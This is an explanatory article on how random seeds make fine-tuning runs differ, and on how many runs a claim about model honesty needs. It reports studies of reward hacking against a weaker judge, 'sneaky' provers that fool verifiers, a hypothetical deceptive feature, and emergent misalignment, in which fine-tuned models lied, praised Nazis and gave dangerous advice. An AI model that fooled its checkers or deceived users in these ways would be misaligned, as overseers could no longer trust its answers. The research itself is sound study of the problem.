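# Seed-to-Seed Variance in Fine-Tuned Models and How Many Runs an Honesty Claim Needs

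## Random seeds, repeated training runs and claims about honesty

A random seed is a number that fixes the random choices a computer makes while it trains a machine-learning model. Training a language model adjusts the weights of a neural network, often billions of numbers, until the network predicts or answers text well. The program may draw the starting weights at random, shuffle the training examples, or sample answers from the partly trained model. The rest of the procedure is the recipe, which consists of the starting model, the data, the reward, the settings and the length of training. A run is one complete execution of a recipe and produces one model. A second run with the same recipe but a different seed produces a model with different weights.

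Researchers often train only one model per recipe, because runs cost money and two runs of the same recipe usually get nearly the same scores on ordinary tests. This is riskier when the claim concerns honesty, which here means that a model gives the answer it has grounds to think true. If a developer trains one model with a reward designed to keep it honest and finds that it answers honestly in tests, that result doesn't show whether the same training would have produced an honest model with another seed. This matters to anyone who plans to repeat, extend or copy the training.

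### Where chance enters training

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of training for a family of open language models. Pretraining the 32-billion-parameter model took about 47 days on as many as 1,024 processors. In this stage, the network starts from random weights and learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of web pages, academic papers and code. About nine days of further training followed. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate good answers to example questions. A shorter stage then trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. Finally, in reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own answers, a program or another model scored them, and training made high-scoring answers more likely. Fine-tuning in the broad sense covers all the training after pretraining.

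The same project illustrates the difference between a recipe and a run. For supervised fine-tuning, the team launched four jobs in parallel, each with a different learning rate (the size of the adjustment at each step), so it ran four recipes once each. The results could show which learning rate performed best in those runs, but not how much any one result would have changed with a new seed.

A seed controls different things at different stages of training. In pretraining, it sets the initial weights and the order of the data. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues pretrained small models at five sizes with nine new seeds each. Their code shuffles documents before packing them into training sequences, so a new seed changed the contents of the sequences as well as their order. Fine-tuning on examples leaves less to chance because every run starts from the same pretrained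 weights. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the seed set the order of the examples and the starting values of part of an adapter, a small set of extra weights that training adds to the model. Reinforcement learning adds another source of randomness because the model trains on sampled answers. Each batch of answers changes the model that writes the next batch, so a lucky answer early on can alter what the model tries later. The scoring may also be random. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues used a language model as judge (RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback). They averaged eight sampled verdicts per answer, and they expected less variation between runs when a deterministic answer checker replaced the judge.

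Runs reported under different seeds may not differ in every source of randomness. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026) reports results over three seeds, but its code used the seed only to set the initial weights, not to shuffle the data, so all three runs saw the training examples in the same order. The paper therefore treats its spread as a lower bound. Using the same seed also does not guarantee the same model. The *Reproducibility* page in the documentation for PyTorch, a widely used training library, warns that results may differ between types of processor even with the seed held fixed.

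### How a small difference becomes a different model

Suppose a network is trained to sort pictures into two classes, where every training picture in one class shows, for example, a blue circle and every training picture in the other shows a red square. Sorting by colour and sorting by shape both classify every training picture correctly, so the training data don't favour either rule. On new pictures with the colours swapped, the two rules always give opposite answers.

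Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, used this case in a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, and noted that in practice the network learns colour every time. Training favours some rules over others, a tendency researchers call inductive bias, and when the bias is strong, every seed leads to the same rule. Having two rules that fit the data is therefore necessary but not sufficient for runs to disagree. The seed matters when both rules are about equally easy to reach. A small early advantage can then decide which rule the network learns, because once it sorts the training pictures correctly by colour, hardly any error remains to push it towards shape.

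Changing a single weight at the very start of training can lead a network to a different solution. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) showed this in *The Butterfly Effect* with an image classifier. They trained it up to a chosen moment, copied it, changed one copy slightly, and then trained both copies with the same data order and other random choices. To check whether the copies had reached different solutions, they measured the error along a straight line between the two sets of final weights. A rise in error partway along the line, called a barrier, means that the two networks sit in separate low-error regions. The same change made after only 0.5% of training had a much smaller effect.

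Fine-tuning starts from a network well past that chaotic phase, and Kwok and colleagues found pretrained networks orders of magnitude more stable than freshly initialized ones. But larger disturbances, especially early ones, still separated fine-tuning runs, and for some language tasks more pretraining made fine-tuning less stable. Barriers are also defined by weights and error, so two networks separated by one could both be perfectly honest, and only tests of behavior can show whether they are.

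The colour-and-shape case applies directly to honesty. One rule could be "give the answer the evidence supports" and the other "give the answer the checker will accept". The two rules earn the same reward on every training question where the checker judges correctly. They give different answers on questions where the checker can be fooled, so a test set needs such questions to show which rule a model follows.

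### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) stated the problem in general form in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified when it could return many different models whose expected error on in-distribution test cases is close to the best attainable. These cases come from the same source as the training data but are held back from training. Because the procedure selects only on this error, arbitrary choices such as the seed determine which of these models it returns. This matters when the models disagree out-of-distribution, on cases drawn from a different source, as they often do.

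The simplest example from D'Amour and colleagues is an epidemic model with two unknowns: β, the rate at which infected people pass the disease on, and D, the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, almost everyone is still susceptible and infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. If infections grow at 0.2 a day, β = 0.4 with D = 5 fits as well as β = 0.3 with D = 10. But by the model's standard formula, about 15% of the population is infected at the peak under the first pair and about 30% under the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model step by step, the starting guess for D determined the forecast, and equally good fits could predict peaks that differed by orders of magnitude.

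Deep networks behaved similarly. The team trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the seed. On the ordinary test, the copies averaged 75.9% correct with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test pictures, they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's ordinary score barely predicted its pixelated score. On pictures with altered brightness, however, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points. Saying that a training recipe has low variance therefore means little without naming the measure. The team also found that language models with steady test scores varied in other behavior, including across 100 fine-tuning runs of the model BERT.

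D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a more familiar kind of failure, which they call structural. In a case they cite, a classifier for skin lesions relied on the surgical ink that doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. Ink predicted cancer in the training pictures, so any model that scored well on them would tend to use it, whatever its seed. A reward meant to keep a model honest can fail in either way. If the checker regularly scores a persuasive falsehood above the truth, most runs can be expected to drift the same way, and a good test of one run may expose the fault. If it scores both the same, some runs may turn out honest and others not, and testing a single run can easily miss the problem. D'Amour and colleagues argue that an extra requirement can resolve underspecification with no loss of ordinary accuracy, because some of the models that score equally well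 already meet it. A structural failure calls for different data or a different reward.

### Path dependence

Training is path dependent if the order of events along the way decides which of the solutions left open by underspecification it reaches. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, a post on the Alignment Forum (a website for AI safety research), gives a schematic example. Feature A helps feature C to form, feature B helps feature D, and C and D exclude each other. If A forms before B, the model ends with C. The post supposes that C is associated with accepting human correction and D with deception, so a chance event early in training would decide whether the model accepts correction or deceives. In a training recipe with low path dependence, the order would not matter, perhaps because a later, more efficient feature eliminates both C and D.

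The post divides path dependence into properties that may or may not occur together, including how much runs vary, whether they form distinct clusters or spread out evenly, and whether an inspection halfway through training predicts the finished model. High path dependence has an advantage if early traits persist, because an early honesty check then remains useful. The drawback is that two laboratories following nearly the same recipe could end up with models that differ in honesty.

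People still disagree about how path dependent real training is, and the post takes no side. One commenter would have bet "pretty strongly" that most current architectures show basically none. Another pointed to reinforcement learning, where papers often report quite different results from different seeds, and noted how hard it is to prove two models equivalent on every input. Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence, partly because of arithmetic experiments in which networks do badly for a long time and then learn the exact algorithm. Another forum post, *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning*, argues for higher path dependence in large language models. It suggests that pretraining stops long before these models converge, leaving several usable sets of features, and that different fine-tuning runs pick different ones. This explanation is speculative,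 and later experiments by Kwok and colleagues count against part of it. It implies that longer pretraining should make fine-tuning more stable, but in several of their language-model tests longer pretraining made it less stable.

Large collections of runs support neither extreme. Van der Wal and colleagues found mostly consistent accuracy across their 50 pretraining runs, with two outliers, both at the largest size and both with sudden spikes in training error. Even so, models of the same size that differed only in seed agreed only moderately on individual answers, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their models had at most 410 million parameters, far fewer than models in everyday use. It seems safest to treat path dependence as specific to each training recipe and behavior, and to measure it each time.

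### Oversight training

In oversight training, developers use a judge, a checker or an opposing model so that honest answers receive more reward. In debate, one player proposes a solution, another attacks it, and a judge, usually a weaker model, picks the winner. Kenton and colleagues trained a single model to play both parts on mathematics problems. If the solver's reward is r, the critic's is 1 − r, so the critic gains by exposing real errors, but also by inventing errors that the judge believes. Prover–verifier games train the checker as well. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained small verifiers to predict whether a solution is correct, "helpful" provers to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and "sneaky" provers to write wrong ones that fool it. The resulting answers are easier to check but less often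 right than those of a model trained for correctness alone. To avoid this loss of accuracy, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, propose training one model to solve the problem and another to rewrite the solution in checkable form. Checked rewards are simpler, because a program just compares the final answer with a known correct one. All of these methods reward something close to honesty, such as a correct final answer or a judge's approval, rather than honesty itself, so runs trained the same way can still differ in honesty.

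### Three claims about honesty

"This training keeps models honest" can stand for three different claims, and evidence for one of them often passes for evidence for another.

The most modest claim is that one particular model is honest. Testing it requires asking that model many questions, including out-of-distribution questions and, above all, questions where a false answer would have fooled the checker. More questions give a tighter estimate of the honesty rate, the share of test cases on which the model gives the answer it has grounds to think true. This claim doesn't require a second training run, and a company that will deploy exactly these weights may need no further evidence.

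A stronger claim is that this recipe yields honest models. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) distinguish an artifact, which is one trained model, from the procedure that produced it. They released 25 pretraining runs of BERT so that others could study the procedure. Each run counts as one observation of a procedure, so asking one model ten thousand more questions still leaves a sample of one. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, the variation between runs was roughly twice as large as the error bar researchers usually report, which reflects only the choice of test questions. D'Amour and colleagues advise interpreting a single stress test as describing one trained model, not the learning algorithm.

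Sellam and colleagues summarize a procedure by its average score over seeds, but an average can mislead when the score measures honesty. If nine runs reach an honesty rate of 98% and a tenth reaches 30%, the mean is 91%, which describes none of the ten models. A developer who will train once and deploy the result needs to know the failure probability, which is the chance that a new run scores below a preset honesty cut-off. Estimating it requires several runs with fresh seeds, each scored separately, and a smaller failure probability takes more runs to establish.

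Those runs must also be an unselected sample. According to *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes another family of fine-tuned models, scores after supervised fine-tuning varied noticeably with the seed, and the developers kept the best single run at each size. This is a sensible way to get a good model, but the best run's score overstates what the recipe usually delivers. If developers select for honesty in the same way, a published model can be honest while most of the unpublished models from the same recipe are not.

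The most ambitious claim is that a longer or larger run of the recipe will stay honest. Repeating short runs cannot establish this, however many seeds they cover, because changing the length or size of a run changes the recipe. When Kenton and colleagues trained the solver against the judge alone, accuracy on fresh problems peaked at about 73% and then fell, while the reward kept climbing as the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. When they added a critic, accuracy peaked at about 75% and held for many more steps. Someone who had stopped the judge-only runs near their peak would have seen no problem under any seed. In mathematics, developers can detect the decline with an answer key, but the fields where they most need a judge have no key, so it isn't obvious when to stop training.

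Developers sometimes extend successful runs. After releasing Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues continued their best reinforcement learning run, which had taken about five days, for another 21. A claim about a model's honesty after such an extension needs runs of the full length, with honesty scored at intervals during training and at the end.

The evidence on model size is mixed. Kenton and colleagues found that models exploited a weaker judge faster, and using a larger model with the same judge also widens the gap in ability between model and judge. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that larger models trained from different seeds become similar again faster late in pretraining, while the smallest never do. Larger models might therefore vary less from seed to seed and still all become dishonest under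 a judge they can outwit.

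## How differently identical training runs can generalize

Scores from repeated runs of one recipe can scatter across a wide range, lie close together apart from a rare exception, or split into two groups. All three patterns can produce the same average, so a developer needs to know which one occurred. The clearest demonstrations come from old or very small models, which researchers could train hundreds of times. These experiments tested whether a model had learned the intended rule or an easier one that works about as well in training. They did not measure honesty, but training under an imperfect checker leaves the same two possibilities open.

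### A wide spread in BERT

BERT, which Google released in 2018, was among the most widely used language models of its day. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of it to judge whether one sentence implies another. Every run started from the same pretrained weights and went through the training examples three times. The seed changed only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the small classifier that turns BERT's output into a verdict.

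The 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on new sentence pairs from MNLI, the collection that supplied their training data. Two models gave the same label to 93.1% of pairs on average, and on 72% of pairs the 100 models were either all right or all wrong.

The team then tested the models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to answer "implies" whenever every word of the second sentence also appears in the first. It gives the right answer on an MNLI pair such as "Finally she turned back to him" and "She turned to him". HANS includes pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". The second sentence uses the same words but reverses who visited whom, so a model that relies on the shortcut wrongly answers "implies". On these subject–object swaps, where guessing would score 50%, the models' scores ranged from 0%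 to 66%, with a mean of 19% and a standard deviation of 17 points.

Most of HANS did not produce such a spread. Every model failed on passive sentences, scoring at most 4% on pairs like "The senators were helped by the managers" and "The senators helped the managers". This looks like a structural failure in the sense of D'Amour and colleagues, since it appeared with every seed and testing any single run would have revealed it. Performance on the swaps looks underspecified, because the same training data produced models that always failed and models that usually succeeded, so someone who had trained only one model could have reported either result in good faith.

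McCoy and colleagues suspected that the runs generalized differently because training can reach many low-error solutions equally easily. To reduce the variation, they proposed using models with stronger inductive biases or training data that cover more kinds of sentences. They also guessed that results would vary more if the pretraining were repeated too. Later work on other models is consistent with that guess. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) attributes 89.9% of the variance in its fine-tuning outcomes to the pretraining seed.

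Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, studied the same 100 models and found two groups within the wide spread of results. Like Kwok and colleagues, they looked for barriers between the models' weights. There were mostly no large barriers among the models that did well on the word-overlap pairs, or among those that did badly, but there were barriers between the two groups. The larger group was sensitive to sentence structure, while the smaller one treated a sentence as an unordered bag of words.

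Neither group was better at everything. HANS also tests a second shortcut, assuming that a sentence implies every clause inside it, so that "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would imply "The artist slept". Models that avoided this shortcut tended to belong to the bag-of-words group. Which group a researcher judged better would therefore have depended on which of the two tests they used. The same could happen with honesty tests if each covers only one way of misleading people.

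The grouping explains only part of the spread, since models near the boundary showed intermediate behavior. It also suggests that more training might have helped only some models. When Juneja and colleagues tracked runs on a second task, recognizing paraphrases, some shortcut models near the boundary drifted towards the larger group, while models well inside either group settled more firmly there. An early check might therefore predict how a run will end. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the two groups of BERT models differ mostly in their later layers.

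BERT is an old model, and some of its weaknesses have faded. *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (2022) found that larger models generally relied less on word overlap and that longer training usually reduced this reliance further, with some exceptions. But much newer models still show steady scores on ordinary tests and unsteady scores elsewhere. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy fine-tuned a speech-recognition model with 2 billion parameters under six seeds. All trainable weights started from identical values, so the seed could affect only the order of the data and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training.

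On held-back recordings from the training source, the six models' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a collection of volunteer recordings, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the model with the best score on the first test had the worst on the second. Three runs of an 8-billion-parameter version differed by up to 0.06 points on the first test and 2.66 on the second. The study was mainly about how unequally a model serves different groups of speakers. For Black speakers, who had the highest error rates, the six runs spanned 4.68 points, while the usual error bar for a single run was 1.76 points wide.

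More training did not reliably reduce this variation. Increasing the training data from 460 hours to 960 hours of more varied speech shrank the seed's effect on most of the fairness measures. But the effect had grown between 100 and 460 hours, and it grew again when the team trained on the 460 hours three times instead of once. A developer can't assume that training longer with the same recipe will reduce the differences between seeds.

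### A rare outlier among maze agents

Even if 100 runs behave alike, the next may be very different. Evidence of this comes from reinforcement learning agents in simple mazes. In 2022, Di Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze. When they then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues a goal its designers did not intend.

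Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, investigated whether the agent had learned "yellow" instead of "line". They simplified the maze until a training run took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, and trained over 1,000 agents. The first 100 learned to reach a yellow line and differed only in the seed, which set the network's starting weights and the mazes it practised in. The researchers then tested each agent in the same 1,000 new mazes. They measured preference as the share of mazes in which the agent reached one object before the other, and competence as the number of steps it took to reach an object, which was about 4 for a trained agent and about 96 for a random one.

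When choosing between a yellow gem and a red line, most agents strongly preferred the gem. Several had no preference, though they found their way just as well. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line, while others still chose the gem, and most stayed competent. The same agents took both tests, so they already differed during the first test in ways its results did not show.

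Ramanauskas and Şimşek explained the disagreement by the way a computer stores colour. The agent receives an image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow is bright in both the red and green grids. An agent could earn the full reward in training by using either grid to find the yellow line, so the choice of grid was arbitrary, yet it largely accounted for the agent's apparent preference for colour or shape. An agent that relies on the red grid can see the yellow gem but not the green line. If an agent relies on the green grid, the green line looks the same to it as the yellow line did in training.

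A further experiment supported this account. The textured backgrounds of the original mazes were not equally bright in all three grids, which could have favoured one grid, so the researchers trained 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds. Offered a red line and a green line, these agents split about evenly, although many had no strong preference. An agent's choice between the two lines accounted for 56% of the variation in how often it chose a yellow gem over a red line. But the explanation is incomplete. A red line on black shows up in only one grid, so agents trained to reach it should all have learned the same thing. Offered a yellow line and a red gem, they still split roughly in half, and the researchers could not explain why.

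To look for rarer behavior, the researchers trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is bright in all three grids. They tested every agent with 11 pairs of objects, in 1,000 mazes per pair. Only Agent-439 strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating very well. Another agent, Agent-2875, did worse than random movement when both lines were pure red, green or blue.

The figure of 1 in 512 rests on a single case, Agent-439, so it is weak evidence of how often such agents occur. The researchers searched 22 measurements for each agent for anything unusual, and a search like that will usually turn something up. They dismissed one of their own finds as almost certainly a statistical fluke. Agent-439 is harder to dismiss, because its preference was strong across 1,000 mazes. The rate also depends on what counts as odd. Leaving out the fluke, the published list includes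 nine of the 512 agents, so nearly 2% were unusual in some way.

Agent-439 would also have been easy to miss. The two outliers that van der Wal and colleagues found among their language models had spikes in training error, so anyone watching the training could have caught them. A competent agent with an unusual goal may show no such spikes. Finding it requires a preference test that offers the right pair of objects.

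Ramanauskas and Şimşek inferred that some large models might be similar outliers because of the seed alone, though nobody could afford to check by training a frontier model hundreds of times. They therefore advised caution about explanations of a model's behavior, which might hold for one trained model but not for another run of the same recipe. They also admitted that their maze may have been too simple for agents to learn a meaningful idea of shape, and that real images rarely contain such pure colours. Their experiment shows that a competent outlier is possible but doesn't estimate how common such outliers are in language models.

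Later maze experiments have focused more on the training setup than on the seed. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 298 agents on one goal or on two in succession, sometimes with a distracting object present, and tested them on 276 pairs of objects. In their mazes, shape usually mattered more than colour, so the original preference for the yellow gem was not a general rule. Goals from the first stage of training often survived the second. Using one score per object, the researchers could predict which of two objects an agent would choose more often in about 90% of held-out pairs.

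Much of an agent's behavior thus follows from its training history. But Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed, which they list as a limitation. They argue that their many closely related training histories partly make up for this. That is reasonable for average trends, but not for individual agents. If an outlier like Agent-439 had appeared, they couldn't have told whether the seed or the sequence of goals was responsible.

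*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains mathematically why training can tolerate a wrong goal. If the intended goal and a substitute call for different actions in only a few training situations, an agent that pursues the substitute loses almost no reward on average. The paper proposes training the agent to minimize its regret in the situation where that regret is largest, instead of maximizing its average reward. Regret is the gap between the best possible reward and the reward the agent gets. The paper proves that an agent that comes close to this target is protected against goal misgeneralization. However, the method needs a reward that is correct in those rare situations, and if a judge can't recognize a persuasive falsehood, the measured regret for telling it is zero.

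### Two clusters, and why the mean misleads

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, tested whether small transformers of different sizes could solve longer problems than those they had trained on. In one task, the models trained on adding numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers, with 200 seeds per size. In another, they trained on counting from one number to another in sequences of up to 30 numbers and were tested on sequences of 60, with 250 seeds per size. At many sizes the results were bimodal: some runs solved the longer problems, others largely failed, and few fell in between.

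In such a case, the mean is pS + (1 − p)F, where p is the chance that a run succeeds, S is the average score of successful runs, and F is the average score of failed ones. A rise in the mean therefore doesn't show whether success became more likely or the successful runs got better.

The team's grammar experiment comes closest to the problem of honesty, because the models could learn either of two complete rules. They were trained to turn statements into questions. Given "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", a model that follows the correct rule, which depends on sentence structure, produces "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A model that moves the first auxiliary verb to the front produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Every question in the training data fitted both rules. The training data also contained statements for the models to copy, and the team varied how many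 of these had a structure that favoured the correct rule. The test used only sentences for which the two rules produce different questions, so a model that always followed the correct rule scored 100% and one that always followed the other scored 0%.

When 90% of the copied statements favoured the correct rule, three-layer models clustered around 70%. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0%. If 70 of 100 six-layer models had scored 100% and the rest 0%, their mean would have matched that of the three-layer models. But every three-layer model follows the correct rule only some of the time, whichever seed produced it, while a six-layer model follows it either always or never. An average honesty rate of 70% could likewise describe either pattern, and readers need the score of each run to tell which.

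Strict scoring can also create the appearance of clusters. If one wrong digit makes a whole 40-digit answer wrong, small differences in skill may look like the difference between success and failure. Zhao and colleagues therefore also scored the addition models on a continuous measure, how badly each one predicted the hardest token of an answer, and still found two clusters. Across 80 seeds of a language model, multiple-choice results fell into clusters but the error on ordinary training text had a single smooth peak, so a developer who tracked only that error would have had no reason to suspect the clusters.

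### Resetting part of a large model

Pretraining a large language model 80 times would cost far too much, so Zhao and colleagues used partial reinitialization. They kept most of the pretrained weights of two open Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, but gave new random values to the final attention layer and to the output layer, which turns the network's internal state into a choice of token. They then trained each model again on a mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice exam. Each new set of random values stood in for a new run.

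When MMLU made up 5% of the mixture, most of the 80 smaller models scored close to 0% because they didn't produce a valid answer letter. When it made up 10%, the models formed two clusters, one still near 0% and the other at or above 25%, the score for guessing. When it made up more than 20%, all 80 scored roughly at the guessing level or better. All runs of the larger model already scored around or above 25% when MMLU made up 10% of the mixture. The larger model also formed clusters with other mixtures, although those runs used 20 seeds per mixture, according to an appendix.

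These clusters mainly separate models that had relearned how to answer a multiple-choice question from models that had not. They are weaker evidence about knowledge and no direct evidence about honesty. The method may also understate variation between runs in one way and overstate it in another. All the runs share most of their pretrained weights, which leaves out the variation that repeated pretraining would add. But resetting layers damages the model, and some of the spread may come from how well each run repairs the damage, which ordinary fine-tuning doesn't involve. Partial reinitialization can show that a behavior can split into clusters in a model of this size, but the share of failures it produces isn't a reliable estimate for an intact model.

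A more ordinary kind of training can also produce clusters. *Below the Noise Floor* (2026) reports them in distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. The small model had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on about 700 examples. The paper concludes that some runs collapse but makes no claim about how often, because it had only three to six seeds per condition.

### How the chance of success changes with size

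In the addition task, the smallest models never managed the longer sums. Highly successful runs appeared suddenly once the networks had three layers, and the share of successful runs then rose gradually with size. Researchers who train only one model per size could miss this gradual rise. If the chance of success at four increasing sizes is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, their most likely result is failure at the first two sizes and success at the last two, which looks like a sudden leap in ability between the second and the third. Zhao and colleagues argue that some of the famous jumps in what language models can do arose this way.

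Larger networks didn't always do better. In the counting task, wider networks succeeded less often over part of the range of widths, even though the successful runs kept getting better. Single-layer networks of every width failed on the longer sequences, despite near-perfect scores at the lengths they were trained on.

The seed seems to matter most when a task is only just within a model's reach. *The two clocks and the innovation window* (2026) trained small generative models on data that follow a hidden rule. Repeated runs learned an easier rule at nearly the same moment, but only one of three runs of one type of model learned a harder rule, even with a large training set. Three runs per setting is very few, but the pattern agrees with the Qwen2.5 results, where clusters appeared at mixtures between those too thin for almost any run and those rich enough for all. Fehlauer and colleagues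 found a related pattern in ordinary language models, where models from different seeds come to agree sooner and more reliably on common words than on rare ones.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of what happens inside the network. A transformer contains many attention heads. For each token, a head assigns weights to the earlier tokens, which determine which of them the model draws on. Some tasks require a very particular pattern of weights. To repeat a string of digits, for example, a model has to find the place in the first copy that matches its current place in the second, then look at the digit that came next.

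The team studied language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each. They used checkpoints saved during training to find when each model first completed a repeated string correctly. At the smaller sizes, some seeds never did. At 160 and 410 million parameters, all ten seeds succeeded, though at different times, and larger models learned the task earlier on average. The ability appeared abruptly, between one checkpoint and the next.

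To test whether attention was responsible, the researchers took the last checkpoint before a model succeeded and replaced the attention patterns of up to 16 heads with those from the next checkpoint, leaving all other weights unchanged. This recovered most of the missing ability. In artificial tasks where the correct pattern was known, they also pushed the heads towards it during training, and the models learned almost immediately. Learning the correct pattern therefore seems to be the hard part, and chance plays a large role in when this happens in a run.

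More heads made the patterns easier to learn in the artificial tasks. The researchers suspect that each head searches separately, so a larger model has more chances to succeed. If each head has a 5% chance of finding the pattern in a given period, the chance that at least one of 8 heads finds it is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. With 32 heads, it is about 81%. Real tasks are less simple because several heads often have to learn complementary patterns.

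This evidence comes from models with fewer than a billion parameters and from elementary skills, which the team tested mostly on one example each. It also concerns abilities, and honesty is only partly an ability. More training may teach a run to copy a string, but the reward does not push a run to change if it already earns full reward with the wrong rule. In the grammar experiment, the larger models applied their rule more consistently, but the seed still affected which rule they applied. Similarly, a larger model may be more likely to work out the true answer without being more likely to give it.

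## Repeated fine-tuning runs and the spread of untruthful or harmful behavior

Fine-tuning a language model on one narrow kind of bad behavior can make it deceptive or hostile on subjects the training didn't cover. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and named it emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had an undisclosed security flaw. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) lists the resulting behavior in conversations unrelated to code, including praise for Nazis, lies about factual questions and dangerous medical advice. These experiments bear more directly on honesty than mazes or artificial grammar tasks do, because they test full-sized language models for lying and malice.

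The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley's team found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions it had selected, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions it had fixed in advance. Most of the misalignment disappeared when the team presented the same flawed code as material for a security course.

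### Why a narrow lesson spreads

A model trained on insecure code can fit its examples by learning only to write insecure code, or by learning to behave badly in general, since a malicious assistant would write the same code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation of why models often learn the general behavior. During pretraining, a model learns to imitate many kinds of character, some of them malicious. Strengthening a malicious character reduces the training error by making the flawed answers more likely, but it also strengthens the character's other habits. The team broke GPT-4o's internal activity down into about 2.1 million components and found one, which they called the toxic persona, that was more active in every misaligned model they examined. Artificially increasing its activity made the original GPT-4o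 misaligned, and decreasing it in misaligned models suppressed the misbehavior.

If both routes are open, the seed might affect how far a model goes down the general one. In *Open problems in emergent misalignment*, a forum post, two members of the original team warned that the size of the effect varies between models fine-tuned identically except for the seed. They advised training at least a couple of models for every setup. One GPT-4o run on the insecure code cost about $32 at the time. They also warned that a misaligned model gives misaligned answers only some of the time, and that tiny changes to a question can greatly change how often it does. A difference between single runs of two recipes may therefore come from the seed, the sampled answers or the wording of the test.

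The seed seems to matter less when the training data is strongly misleading. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on correct, obviously incorrect and subtly incorrect advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and plotted three seeds for each dataset. Incorrect advice produced misalignment in every subject and correct advice did not, so the misalignment looks more like a structural failure than an accident of the seed. Finer comparisons are less secure, because subtly incorrect advice led to only slightly more misalignment on average than obviously incorrect advice, and the evidence connecting a "sarcasm in fiction" component to absurd answers came from one seed per dataset.

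Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a better-behaved solution to the same training problem. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice several times, varying how the learning rate rose and fell during the run, and searched for pairs of runs in which one had learned the advice better and yet stayed better aligned. The largest such difference was small and shrank as they used more test data, so much of the apparent disagreement between runs was probably noise in the test. The result is evidence against the idea that a well-behaved alternative is always easy to find, but it covers one model and one dataset, and the team set out to vary the learning-rate schedule rather than the seed.

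### Twelve open models with two seeds each

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested how reliably emergent misalignment repeats across models and seeds. They reproduced the GPT-4o experiment, then fine-tuned 12 open models of 4 billion to 671 billion parameters with two seeds (100 and 200). Each run was a single pass through 5,400 examples of insecure code, or about 40 steps. Because any fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, they also fine-tuned each model on secure code as a control.

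The main test consisted of 240 unfinished sentences on themes such as deception, power and violence. Each model completed every sentence three times, and another language model scored the completions from 0 to 10, where 10 meant fully aligned. When a sentence began with someone betraying the speaker's trust, the secure-code version of DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote that the speaker ended the friendship, while the insecure-code version wrote that the speaker went after the betrayer with a gun. Schreiber and Goldstein counted a model as misaligned on a seed if its insecure-code version scored significantly worse than its secure-code version (p < 0.05, so a gap this large would arise by chance less than one time in 20).

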